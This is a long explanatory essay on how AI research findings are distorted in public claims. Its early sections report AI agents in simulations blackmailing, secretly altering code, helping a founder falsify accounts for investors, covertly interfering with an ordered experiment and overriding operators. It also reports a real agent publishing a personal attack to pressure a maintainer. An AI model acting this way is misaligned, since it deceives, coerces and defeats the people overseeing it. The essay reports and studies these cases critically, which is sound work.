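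Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios similar in structure to the test. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate did not carry over well to situations far from its training, where it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Later models were not trained on them either, so their scores mean more. But some of those models were trained after the blackmail report had been widely discussed online, and a model whose training data describes a test may recognise it.

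Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations also helped surprisingly little, reducing misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. This result is the better reason to think Anthropic fixed more than the one embarrassing scenario. The company still says its methods cannot rule out Claude taking catastrophic action in some circumstances.

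### Other failures, and an incident outside the laboratory

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures by researchers from Anthropic and other organisations. They found AI agents secretly changing code, helping a user commit fraud, mislabelling records to influence later decisions, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. The paper's summary states that all of this took place in simulations.

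In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failed company had paid himself $35,000 and was sending investors an account of the remaining money. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the notices without the lawyer's approval and, at the founder's request, replaced the line in the accounts that recorded the payment. It refused only when he asked it to invent board approval. In other runs, it refused to send the notice or warned the investors.

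In another scenario, a model objected to an experiment its team had ordered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Ten of the 12 models tested never interfered secretly. With so few runs, a model with no recorded cases of secret interference could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, and Lynch and colleagues warn readers not to rank models by these results. They developed the scenario partly on Gemini, so a different scenario might have made another model look worst.

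Some of Anthropic's newer models interfered too. Claude Opus 4.6, which never blackmailed anyone in the original test, overrode its operators in 13 of 20 runs, though it told them about it. The models were objecting on ethical grounds, so it is debatable whether this is better or worse than obeying. But a buyer who had read that the misbehaviour was gone would probably not expect a model to override its operators.

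Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to accept it. This was not blackmail over a secret, and a single incident doesn't show how often such things happen. But the incident makes it hard to argue that AI agents try to coerce people only when researchers have arranged it.

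### Nuclear weapons in 95% of games

In February 2026, another simulation attracted similar headlines. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Under the rules, the more aggressive side gained territory, and in one scenario the models read in their briefing that they would certainly be destroyed if they did not strike first.

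Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of games. A game counted if one side reached that level once. The category starts with a strike on a military target but also includes two options that only threaten an attack on cities. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games.

The software also caused accidents. Once a model chose any nuclear option, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace its choice with one up to three steps more aggressive, never milder. Accidents occurred in 18 games and caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Payne explains this in the paper and in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay published the same day, but wrongly writes in several of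 the paper's footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war.

New Scientist's headline was "AIs can't stop recommending nuclear strikes in war game simulations". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at the tactical level or above in at most 11% of its moves. It also criticises Payne for including the accidents in his totals. The post's title is a parody, based on only two accidental strategic nuclear wars and one deliberate one in the study.

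TechSpot falsely described the accidents as cases in which the AIs "chose actions" beyond what their own reasoning supported. The monitor that had listed life2vec as an incident also listed Payne's simulation. OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary saying that the models "chose to deploy nuclear weapons in 95%" of scenarios. According to the LessWrong post, a member of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee shared the coverage while discussing related legislation.

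Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) at least made clear in its headline that the wars were simulated, but the games did not measure what a model likes. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses 95% in its headline for games in which both sides signalled a nuclear threat, but further down quotes Payne's 95% for tactical nuclear use. Readers could easily mistake the two figures for the same result.

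The LessWrong post goes too far when it says the public picture was the exact opposite of the truth. Payne quotes models explaining why they had decided on battlefield nuclear strikes, so his main finding is not just the result of accidents. In games that rewarded escalation, these three models usually reached the tactical nuclear level at some point and almost never chose all-out war. Whether they would advise a real government the same way is unknown.

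### The cost of each mistake

A false alarm can lead people to avoid a useful product or officials to regulate the wrong thing. A law against AI systems that blackmail their users would do little to stop an agent that quietly edits a company's accounts. False alarms also damage trust in later warnings. Someone who read in 2025 that Claude would blackmail them, and then used it for a year without trouble, has some reason to ignore the next headline about AI safety, even if it is true.

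Dismissing the tests creates a different risk. A manager who hears that the researchers rigged the experiment may give an AI agent the whole company's email and let it send messages unsupervised. Anthropic recommends requiring human approval for actions that cannot be undone and letting an agent read only what it needs. These precautions cost little compared with a lawsuit and make sense even if the true rate of blackmail is tiny.

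Developers also have less reason to publish such tests if the public responds with panic or ridicule. Anthropic voluntarily ran the blackmail experiments and published the results. If it had not investigated those results, it might have kept training its agents for safety almost entirely on conversations.

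## Governments told that the "black box" problem was solved

In November 2023, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Joe Biden in an open letter about AI regulation that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem. It later made the same claim in evidence to a British House of Lords inquiry. Researchers had made progress on the problem, mostly in very small models, but they were far from solving it. One of the firm's partners has since admitted the claim was false.

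### Numbers that people can read but not explain

A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies and adds them using billions of other numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights automatically during training, so no programmer chooses them. Developers can print out every weight and every number the network computes on the way to an answer. But if the model recommends rejecting a loan application, they cannot tell why from the printout.

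Older software was different. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant because they had put each one there for a reason.

Interpretability is the field that tries to find such explanations for neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes it as "reading an AI's mind". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that for decades most people thought this was impossible, and that Chris Olah was one of the first to attempt it systematically.

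By late 2023, researchers could fully explain a few tiny networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes how one of them did clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network converted each number into an angle and added the angles by rotating around a circle.

Larger models were much harder to interpret. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons, or basic units, in the much older GPT-2. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict when the neuron would be active. Only a little over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

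The scores are low partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Suppose one neuron is active for French text and for recipes, and another for French text and for contracts. Neither is enough to identify French by itself, but if both are active, the text is probably French. Researchers therefore need to look for patterns across many neurons.

Anthropic published a promising way to do this in *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. The researchers recorded the activity of 512 neurons in a small model as it processed a large amount of text. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each recording by combining a few patterns from a long list. This produced more than 4,000 patterns, or "features", many with a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text.

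This was an important result, but the model had only one layer, while large language models have dozens. Even with a list of the features a model can represent, researchers still have to work out how it uses them to reach an answer. Nobody could do that for GPT-4 or any other leading chatbot.

### Why the firm needed the claim

Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of certain powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests (Le, 2024, *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*). The open letter followed on 3 November. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Press Herald that reporting requirements would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and that the order could affect open-source AI.

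In this debate, "open-source model" loosely means one whose weights anyone can download and modify. The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz later called parts of the order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). He meant that the rules would serve the companies already in the lead. Other supporters of open models were less alarmed. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, called the order "good news on paper", though they thought much depended on the details.

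Open models let small companies and universities work with AI that they could not afford to build, which is a reasonable argument for regulating these models lightly. But releasing a model is risky if it is a black box, because nobody knows how it will behave and the developer cannot take it back once thousands of people have downloaded it.

In one sentence, the firm attributed this objection to "advocates for AI safety guidelines", said the problem had been resolved, and concluded that this was "ensuring the integrity of open-source code models". An official who believed this would think that experts could inspect an open model's reasoning before anyone relied on it.

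The conclusion would not follow even if the claim were true. Someone could download a model that researchers understood perfectly and retrain it to write malicious software. The phrase "open-source code" also blurs the difference between a model's code and its weights. The code that runs a neural network can be short and easy for a programmer to read, but most of what the model has learned is in the weights. Publishing both lets outsiders study the model, but they still have to work out what it has learned.

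The firm could have made a sound argument from this. Open models do help interpretability researchers. In 2024, for example, many chatbots wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce looked inside an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found strong activity in places associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

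Andreessen Horowitz has since signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues along these lines. In a passage that Willison quotes, the signatories say that open models allow many researchers to "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". This claim is true, and it supports the same policy as the 2023 sentence.

### From Washington to the House of Lords

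Besides the firm's own partners, the signatories of the letter to Biden included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who then headed AI research at Meta. The heads of several technology companies also signed, among them Tobi Lütke of Shopify and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, which releases open models. A reader in the White House might well have assumed that someone on the list had checked the technical claims.

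The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee received the claim as written evidence for its inquiry into large language models, and Parliament published the evidence on its website. The firm seems to have adapted it from material for an American audience, because *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* still includes the statement that "America's AI leadership is crucial" before turning to the UK. Reusing text is normal in lobbying, but it can carry an error to a second government without anyone checking it again.

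According to If Anyone Builds It, Casado also made the claim to a bipartisan forum in the US Senate.

### What researchers and signatories said

If Anyone Builds It is the companion website to a 2025 book that argues against developing superhuman AI. Its writers want readers to believe that AI is poorly understood, but most of their account of this episode can be traced to earlier sources.

According to the website, Nanda, who ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, had already quoted the head of that team as calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus".

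The admissions by Carmack and Casado go back to a post by Lovely on X in June 2024. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", but added, "I don't care much about that issue". Casado also conceded that it was wrong, but he still had the letter pinned to the top of his X profile when Lovely's article came out some months later. Neither he nor the firm responded to requests for comment for the article.

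Some of the criticism was itself exaggerated. In February 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that the firm had "testified" to the Lords and was either ignorant of its own field or "committing perjury", in a passage preserved on the archive page *A16Z*. The firm had submitted written evidence, which witnesses do not normally give under oath, so perjury is the wrong word. The blog also said that no AI researcher would support the claim, but LeCun, one of the best-known researchers, had signed the letter containing it. His signature lent the claim his authority, though it does not prove that he read or agreed with every sentence.

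### Whether the claim had any effect

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), a summary for the public, mentions people who worry that "we are building machines that will exceed our understanding and control". The full report, from the House of Lords (2024), has sections on testing high-risk models and on auditing. The committee evidently did not conclude that the firm's "recent advancements" had made outside scrutiny unnecessary, though this does not show whether any members believed the claim.

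In July, O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* that the Biden administration would not restrict open models for the time being. This gave the firm much of what it wanted, but many companies and academics had argued for the same outcome, and there is no evidence that the sentence about black boxes affected it.

There is also no evidence that anyone corrected the record. If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to contact either government. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, which lists the inquiry's publications, has only one item dated after Casado's admission, an October 2024 letter from the committee's chair to a senior civil servant. The firm might have corrected its evidence without a new entry on that list, but if it did, none of its critics seem to have noticed.

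A public admission on X is a poor substitute for correcting the evidence. Officials and parliamentary researchers who find it years later are likely to read only the document, because they have no reason to search social media for an old argument about it.

### Did researchers invite the mistake?

After the claim became known, AI safety researchers argued about whether their field had encouraged it. Some thought papers and announcements had made interpretability sound more advanced than it was, and that researchers should write defensively when companies might misuse their words. Others thought this was unfair to researchers who had plainly described how much remained to be done. They believed the firm had misled governments without having been misled itself.

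One disputed example is the statement in Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models". The statement is accurate, but someone outside the field could easily confuse interpretable *features* with interpretable *models*. Labeling many of the patterns inside a model is very different from explaining its answers. Olah's comments to The New York Times about the same work were also easy to quote selectively. He said "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", but only after saying that there were many other challenges ahead.

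Neither statement can have caused the firm's mistake, because both date from May 2024, six months after the letter to Biden. A more likely cause is Anthropic's announcement of its October 2023 result, in which the company wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was now engineering rather than science. An investor might take this to mean that the hard part was over, since investors are used to paying for engineering. But the company, though optimistic, was still describing an obstacle, and its experiment used a one-layer model.

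The firm did not say which advances it had in mind, so it is unclear whether anyone there had read the announcement. Optimistic research news could explain a claim that a solution was close, but it is a weak excuse for telling a president that the problem had been resolved, especially for a firm that invests in AI and has a partner, Casado, with a doctorate in computer science. The firm would have caught the mistake if it had asked an interpretability researcher.

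Lovely's article calls the claim a lie. Casado's retraction shows that the claim was false, but not that whoever wrote it knew it at the time. Carmack's explanation points to carelessness, at least among the signatories. Leaving the letter on display after admitting the error is harder to excuse.

### What researchers can explain now

Three years later, the problem is still unsolved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse-engineering a network as dividing it into parts, working out what each part does and checking whether those descriptions are right. It identifies unsolved problems at every stage and concludes that many of the field's practical benefits depend on solving them. The paper has more than two dozen authors, including Nanda and researchers from Anthropic, so it is good evidence of what specialists thought more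 than a year after the letter.

In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced some of the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore missed much of what GPT-4 was using, even before anyone tried to explain what they meant.

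On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the company's interpretability team would shift towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey reported better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. He wrote that these tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

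Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another partial view. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda was amazed that systems people had feared would be inscrutable "just think in English". He also called this "very fragile", because developers could easily train models in ways that make the written reasoning less informative. Researchers can read this reasoning without understanding the model's weights, so reading it is a way around the black box.

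Given these tools, it is an exaggeration to say that researchers know nothing about what happens inside a model. *If Anyone Builds It* comes close to saying so when it claims that interpretability has not achieved even a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had. The book warns that this is "not a calculated figure", but a reader may still remember it as a measurement. A regulator in 2026 can reasonably ask a company what its monitors detect and how often they fail, but nobody can yet fully explain why a frontier model produced a particular answer.

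## What the cases share and how common the problem is

Each of the eight public claims drew on real research. The table shows what the researchers found, how other people interpreted it, and where the meaning first changed.

| Source result | Public claim | Where the meaning first changed | Direction of error | Who stood to gain | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec scored 78.8% (balanced accuracy) at predicting deaths within four years | An AI calculator predicts when you will die | The paper's introduction and the university's press release | Overstates AI | Imitation sites, news sites | By the researchers within a week, but the fakes continued |
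| A student model was 98.2% accurate on research abstracts | A detector is 98.3% accurate on "your content" | Workado's website | Overstates AI | Workado | Claim dropped by 2024, settlement in 2025 |
| 5 of 100 organisations succeeded with a custom AI tool, and 80 never piloted one | 95% of corporate AI pilots fail | The report itself | Understates AI | News sites, perhaps sellers of AI agents | Only by outside critics |
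| Brain connectivity was weaker during essay-writing with ChatGPT; people did worse just after losing a chatbot | AI damages the brain or erodes ability | The papers' own wording | Overstates harm | News sites, universities | In part, by the MIT researchers |
| AI's time horizon doubled every seven months; 16 programmers were 19% slower with AI | AI will soon replace office workers; AI makes programmers slower | Social media posts and headlines | Both | Both sides of the argument about AI progress | METR published clarifications |
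| GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems | GPT-5 solved ten unsolved problems | An OpenAI executive's post | Overstates AI (critics then understated it) | OpenAI, then its critics | Post deleted, accurate paper a month later |
| Models blackmailed a fictional executive in up to 96% of runs and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of war games | AI will blackmail you; AI chooses nuclear war | Headlines | Overstates danger (some critics understated it) | News sites | The caveats were public from the start |
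| Researchers could fully explain a few tiny networks | The "black box" problem is "resolved" | Andreessen Horowitz's letter to President Biden | Overstates research, understates risk | Andreessen Horowitz | Admitted on X, with no known correction to either government |

All eight cases are unusually well documented, which makes it possible to trace the errors. But they can't show how common such errors are, because people tend to investigate a claim only after it has spread widely or done some harm, and they rarely document accurate headlines. Studies of large numbers of papers, press releases, AI summaries and social media posts give a better idea of frequency, though each team counted something slightly different.

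### Wider scope

Many of the errors involve applying a result more broadly than the research supports. Workado applied a score measured on research abstracts to all kinds of writing, and many people who shared METR's chart treated a result about software tasks as one about work in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this problem in the abstracts of 18,574 papers that test language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, education and law. They had an AI model label each conclusion as about the system tested or about AI in general, then labelled a sample themselves to correct for the model's mistakes. They estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The two researchers sometimes disagreed on the labels, and using only one researcher's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%.

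The audit counts a sentence about "AI" in the same way whether the team tested a dozen leading models or one old model, though only the first team has fairly good grounds for it. The audit's figure is therefore not the share of abstracts that mislead people.

Research on AI in government has similar problems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 and divided AI systems into five types, from rules that programmers write by hand to agents that act on their own. The differences matter to citizens because an official can look up the rule that denied someone a benefit, but cannot do the same with a neural network.

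In 55% of the papers, Rystrøm and colleagues could not tell which type of system the researchers had studied. In 31%, the researchers cited one type to justify their work but studied another. For example, researchers might cite the dangers of opaque risk scores and then study a benefits calculator with readable rules. In 41% of the papers, at least one conclusion was too broad for the system studied.

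One bad claim was enough to count against a paper, so these rates are higher than the share of claims that were wrong. A second researcher reviewed each flagged claim. These reviewers removed 20 of 148 flags but could not add any, so the team probably missed some errors. The sample consists of the most-cited papers, so the rates may not hold for the rest of the field.

Chatbots widen the scope of research too, and many people now read a chatbot's summary instead of the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 AI models with the original abstracts and articles, which came from leading scientific and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as "generalised" if it did any of the following:

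- described a whole category of people or things without a number or a word like "many"
- used the present tense, as in "the drug reduces pain" instead of "the drug reduced pain"
- recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised all 100, between 65 and 80 of its summaries contained one, depending on the prompt. The prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies produced the most summaries with generalised conclusions. Anthropic's Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Summaries that human experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, were not significantly more general than the articles they described.

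Some of these generalisations were probably justified. If a drug has worked in several large trials, it is reasonable to write "the drug reduces pain". Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether each summary went further than the original, not whether the evidence supported the conclusion. They finished testing in March 2025, so their rates may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

### A different measure

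In several cases, people replaced one measure with another that sounded similar. The FTC called the detector's recall its accuracy in a press release, and journalists reported life2vec's balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy. Headline writers covering the MIT essay study treated brain connectivity as a measure of intelligence.

Peters and Chin-Yee's paper itself contains an example of the problem. They write that summaries by some older models were about 2.6 times "more likely" than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions, and that this rose to nine times for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times for Meta's Llama 3.3. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) repeated these figures as likelihoods. But a likelihood cannot exceed 100%, and 39 times a likelihood of 20% would be 780%.

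The figures are odds ratios. The odds are the number of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without one. If 20 of 100 abstracts have one, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 90 of 100 summaries have one, roughly Llama 3.3's result, the odds are 90 to 10, or 9. The odds are then 36 times as high for the summaries, but the share with a generalised conclusion is only four and a half times as high. Llama 3.3 still did very badly, but most readers would take "39 times" as a comparison of shares.

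In health research, a common error of this kind is to report a correlation as a cause. Sumner and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a study finds that stress and drinking wine are correlated, and a newspaper reports that wine causes stress. In their sample of British press releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the research paper did.

### A missing denominator

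The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail depends on counting 80 organisations that never ran a pilot of a custom tool. Most reports about life2vec left out how few people of the ages tested die within four years. Headlines about nuclear war gave the share of games in which either side reached the tactical nuclear level at least once, not the share of moves.

Chatbots often remove quantities from the findings they summarise, and this was the most frequent change in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. If a trial finds that a treatment helped 60% of patients and the summary reads "the treatment helps patients", the summary isn't false, but a reader can't tell whether the treatment helps nearly everyone or only a few people.

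### Missing conditions

Headlines about the blackmail test left out that Anthropic's researchers had designed it to remove the obvious alternatives to blackmail. Many reports of the nuclear war games did not mention that the software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

Reports of biomedical research often leave out the condition that the subjects were mice. Sumner and colleagues found that 36% of press releases about studies on animals, cells or simulations implied more about humans than the papers did.

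In research on language models, the missing detail is often a setting. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 1,044 papers on models with a reasoning mode and found that only 2.2% of the abstracts reported whether it was switched on. Of the papers whose full text they could check, only 21.2% reported this anywhere. Across 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied to the model tested. They propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, in response.

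One estimate illustrates how much the choice of model and tools can affect a result. It starts from a published score of 80.8% on a version of SWE-Bench, the software repair benchmark, and calculates that nine downgrades, including weaker models and fewer tools, would together reduce the score to 9.9%. The estimate is rough because direct comparisons were available for only three of the nine steps, and even those involved changing the model version.

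### A missing date

When US senators cited the 95% figure in January 2026, they did not mention that the pilots dated from 2024 and early 2025. Likewise, anyone who gives seven months as the current doubling time for METR's time horizons is using an old figure.

Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure how far research papers lag behind the technology. They used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score per model. GPT-5 has a score of 150 by definition. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and the difference between two scores shows roughly how far apart the models are.

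One study compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the best model available to the public at the time. The median gap in score across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from a cheaper range. Only 17% of the papers had tested the best model available.

The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Most papers don't give the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication, which gave a median gap of 10.45 points. Assuming a full year reduced the gap to 3.83, because the best model available at that earlier date was weaker. Assuming same-day testing and publication raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52. Researchers who report the date may also choose models more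 carefully, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. Still, anyone who quotes the 10.45 figure should also state the 180-day assumption.

Many papers do not clearly identify the model they used. The audit classified the strongest model as GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others referred only to "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5 by default. Some of those researchers may have used a much better model without recording which one.

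Gringras and Salahshoor note that a large gap between the models a paper tested and the frontier doesn't prove that the paper is wrong. They did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models. A newer model might still fail at a task that an older one failed, and if an old model passed a test, a stronger one would probably pass it too.

The auditors also expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to have tested weaker models than papers with positive conclusions, but they found no clear difference. This gives little support to the idea that researchers reach pessimistic conclusions mainly because they use outdated models, although the labels for "negative" and "positive" were less reliable than planned.

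Ignoring dates can also distort a study of misinformation. *Four out of every ten social media posts contain misinformation* (Mendes, 2026) reports on a University of São Paulo study of 5,000 Instagram and TikTok posts about AI, part of a project covering 2022 to 2025. The researchers found the posts partly through hashtags such as "#chatgpt" and used generative AI to help classify them before checking by hand. They concluded that four in ten contained misinformation.

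One of the researchers' examples is posts that recommend generative AI for calculations, which they consider a task it cannot do. This was a fair criticism of the chatbots of 2022. By the time the university published Mendes's article in April 2026, GPT-5.2 had solved one of Erdős's open problems. Some of the later posts may therefore have been more accurate than the standard the researchers used to judge them. The article does not give the number of posts they marked as false for this reason, so readers cannot correct the figure.

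Another of their results holds regardless of what AI can do. Of every 30 posts, 16 discussed how to use generative AI and four discussed its risks, but only two covered both. Someone who learns about AI from these posts will rarely see its benefits weighed against its risks.

### A borrowed name

The 95% figure spread as an "MIT" finding, although the report was unpublished and not peer-reviewed. Websites with no connection to life2vec used its name to attract visitors. The letter to President Biden made a false claim about AI research, which looked more credible because Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, had signed it.

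None of the large studies above measured how often this happens, and it would be difficult to count. Naming a researcher's university is normal and helps readers find the work. It misleads readers who think the university has checked or endorsed the result, but an article alone doesn't show whether readers thought that.

### Where exaggeration enters

The best evidence about where exaggeration starts comes from health research. Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and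 2015.

The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated, depending on whether the press release had exaggerated in the same way:

| Type of exaggeration | 2011: exaggerated release | 2011: other releases | 2014–15: exaggerated release | 2014–15: other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Correlation reported as cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal or other non-human results applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

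By a rough calculation from the 2011 figures, about three-quarters of the exaggerated stories followed a press release with the same kind of exaggeration. Journalists also added their own exaggerations, but much less often.

The result for advice did not recur in the second study, probably because advice is hard to judge. Bratton and colleagues give the example of a study that links chocolate to a lower risk of disease. If a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much chocolate, the method counts this as exaggeration because the paper gave no advice.

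The other two results are strong but correlational. Everyone may be tempted to exaggerate some papers, including reporters who never see the press release. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they also cite other evidence that press releases are the main source of science news.

Both studies treat the paper as correct, so they can't detect exaggeration by the researchers themselves. This simplification is reasonable in fields such as astrobiology, where *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* found far less speculation in papers than in press releases or news. It would work less well for research on language models, where about half of abstracts already draw conclusions about AI in general.

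Many AI news stories also start with a company's announcement, a preprint or a post on X, without a university press office or a peer-reviewed paper. In the life2vec case, the university's press release helped start the confusion. But Berkeley's release about its chatbot study came months after the first exaggerated headlines, and Workado and Andreessen Horowitz made their claims directly to customers and governments. Press releases probably matter for AI news too, but the percentages from British health research do not show how much.

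### Whether it is getting worse

Conclusions in research on language models seem to be getting broader. In the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor labelled by hand, the share of abstracts that drew conclusions about AI in general rose from 42.4% for 2022–2024 to 59.9% for 2025–2026. The gap between the models tested and the best available also grew, by about four index points a year. Rystrøm and colleagues found no significant change over time in research on government, but with only 91 papers they could easily have missed a modest one.

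Researchers are also using more promotional language. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) found that sensational words in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) analysed 17 million papers published since 2000 and found that promotional language had increased in all 23 fields it covered. The increase accelerated after 2022, as words typical of AI-written text, such as "delve", became more common.

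However, counting words is a crude way to look for exaggeration. Cunningham and colleagues' list includes "novel", "first" and "effective", which are often accurate. An abstract can also mislead without using promotional words, as "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" does in Gringras and Salahshoor's example.

British press releases may have improved. In 2011, 33% exaggerated causal claims, compared with 27% in Bratton and colleagues' sample from 2014 and 2015. Among releases about animal and other non-human research, the share that contained exaggeration fell from 36% to 21%. Bratton and colleagues suggest this second drop may have happened because many of the universities had promised that their press releases would be open about animal research.

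*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* looked for an effect of the 2011 study itself, which was widely publicized when it appeared in December 2014. Exaggerated causal claims fell from 28% of press releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015. The confidence intervals overlap (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%), and the fall may have had other causes, according to the paper.

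### Who gains from exaggeration

Researchers compete for readers, publications and money. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how this pressure leads machine learning researchers to write eye-catching abstracts and introductions. The claims are often stronger than the results later in the paper, though rarely false outright. In the expert interviews reported in *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology*, one reason given for the hype is that researchers promise better treatment to secure funding. One expert said, "We overpromised in comparison to what can be delivered today." *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* describes the same pressure in stem cell research and lists AI among the other fields with a hype problem.

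Universities want publicity, and press officers may believe that exaggeration helps them get it. The evidence for this is unclear. In both British studies, exaggerated press releases were 1 to 12 percentage points more likely to lead to news coverage for all three types of exaggeration, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. A small benefit therefore seems plausible. Adding caveats did not appear to reduce coverage in the 2011 sample, although few press releases had any.

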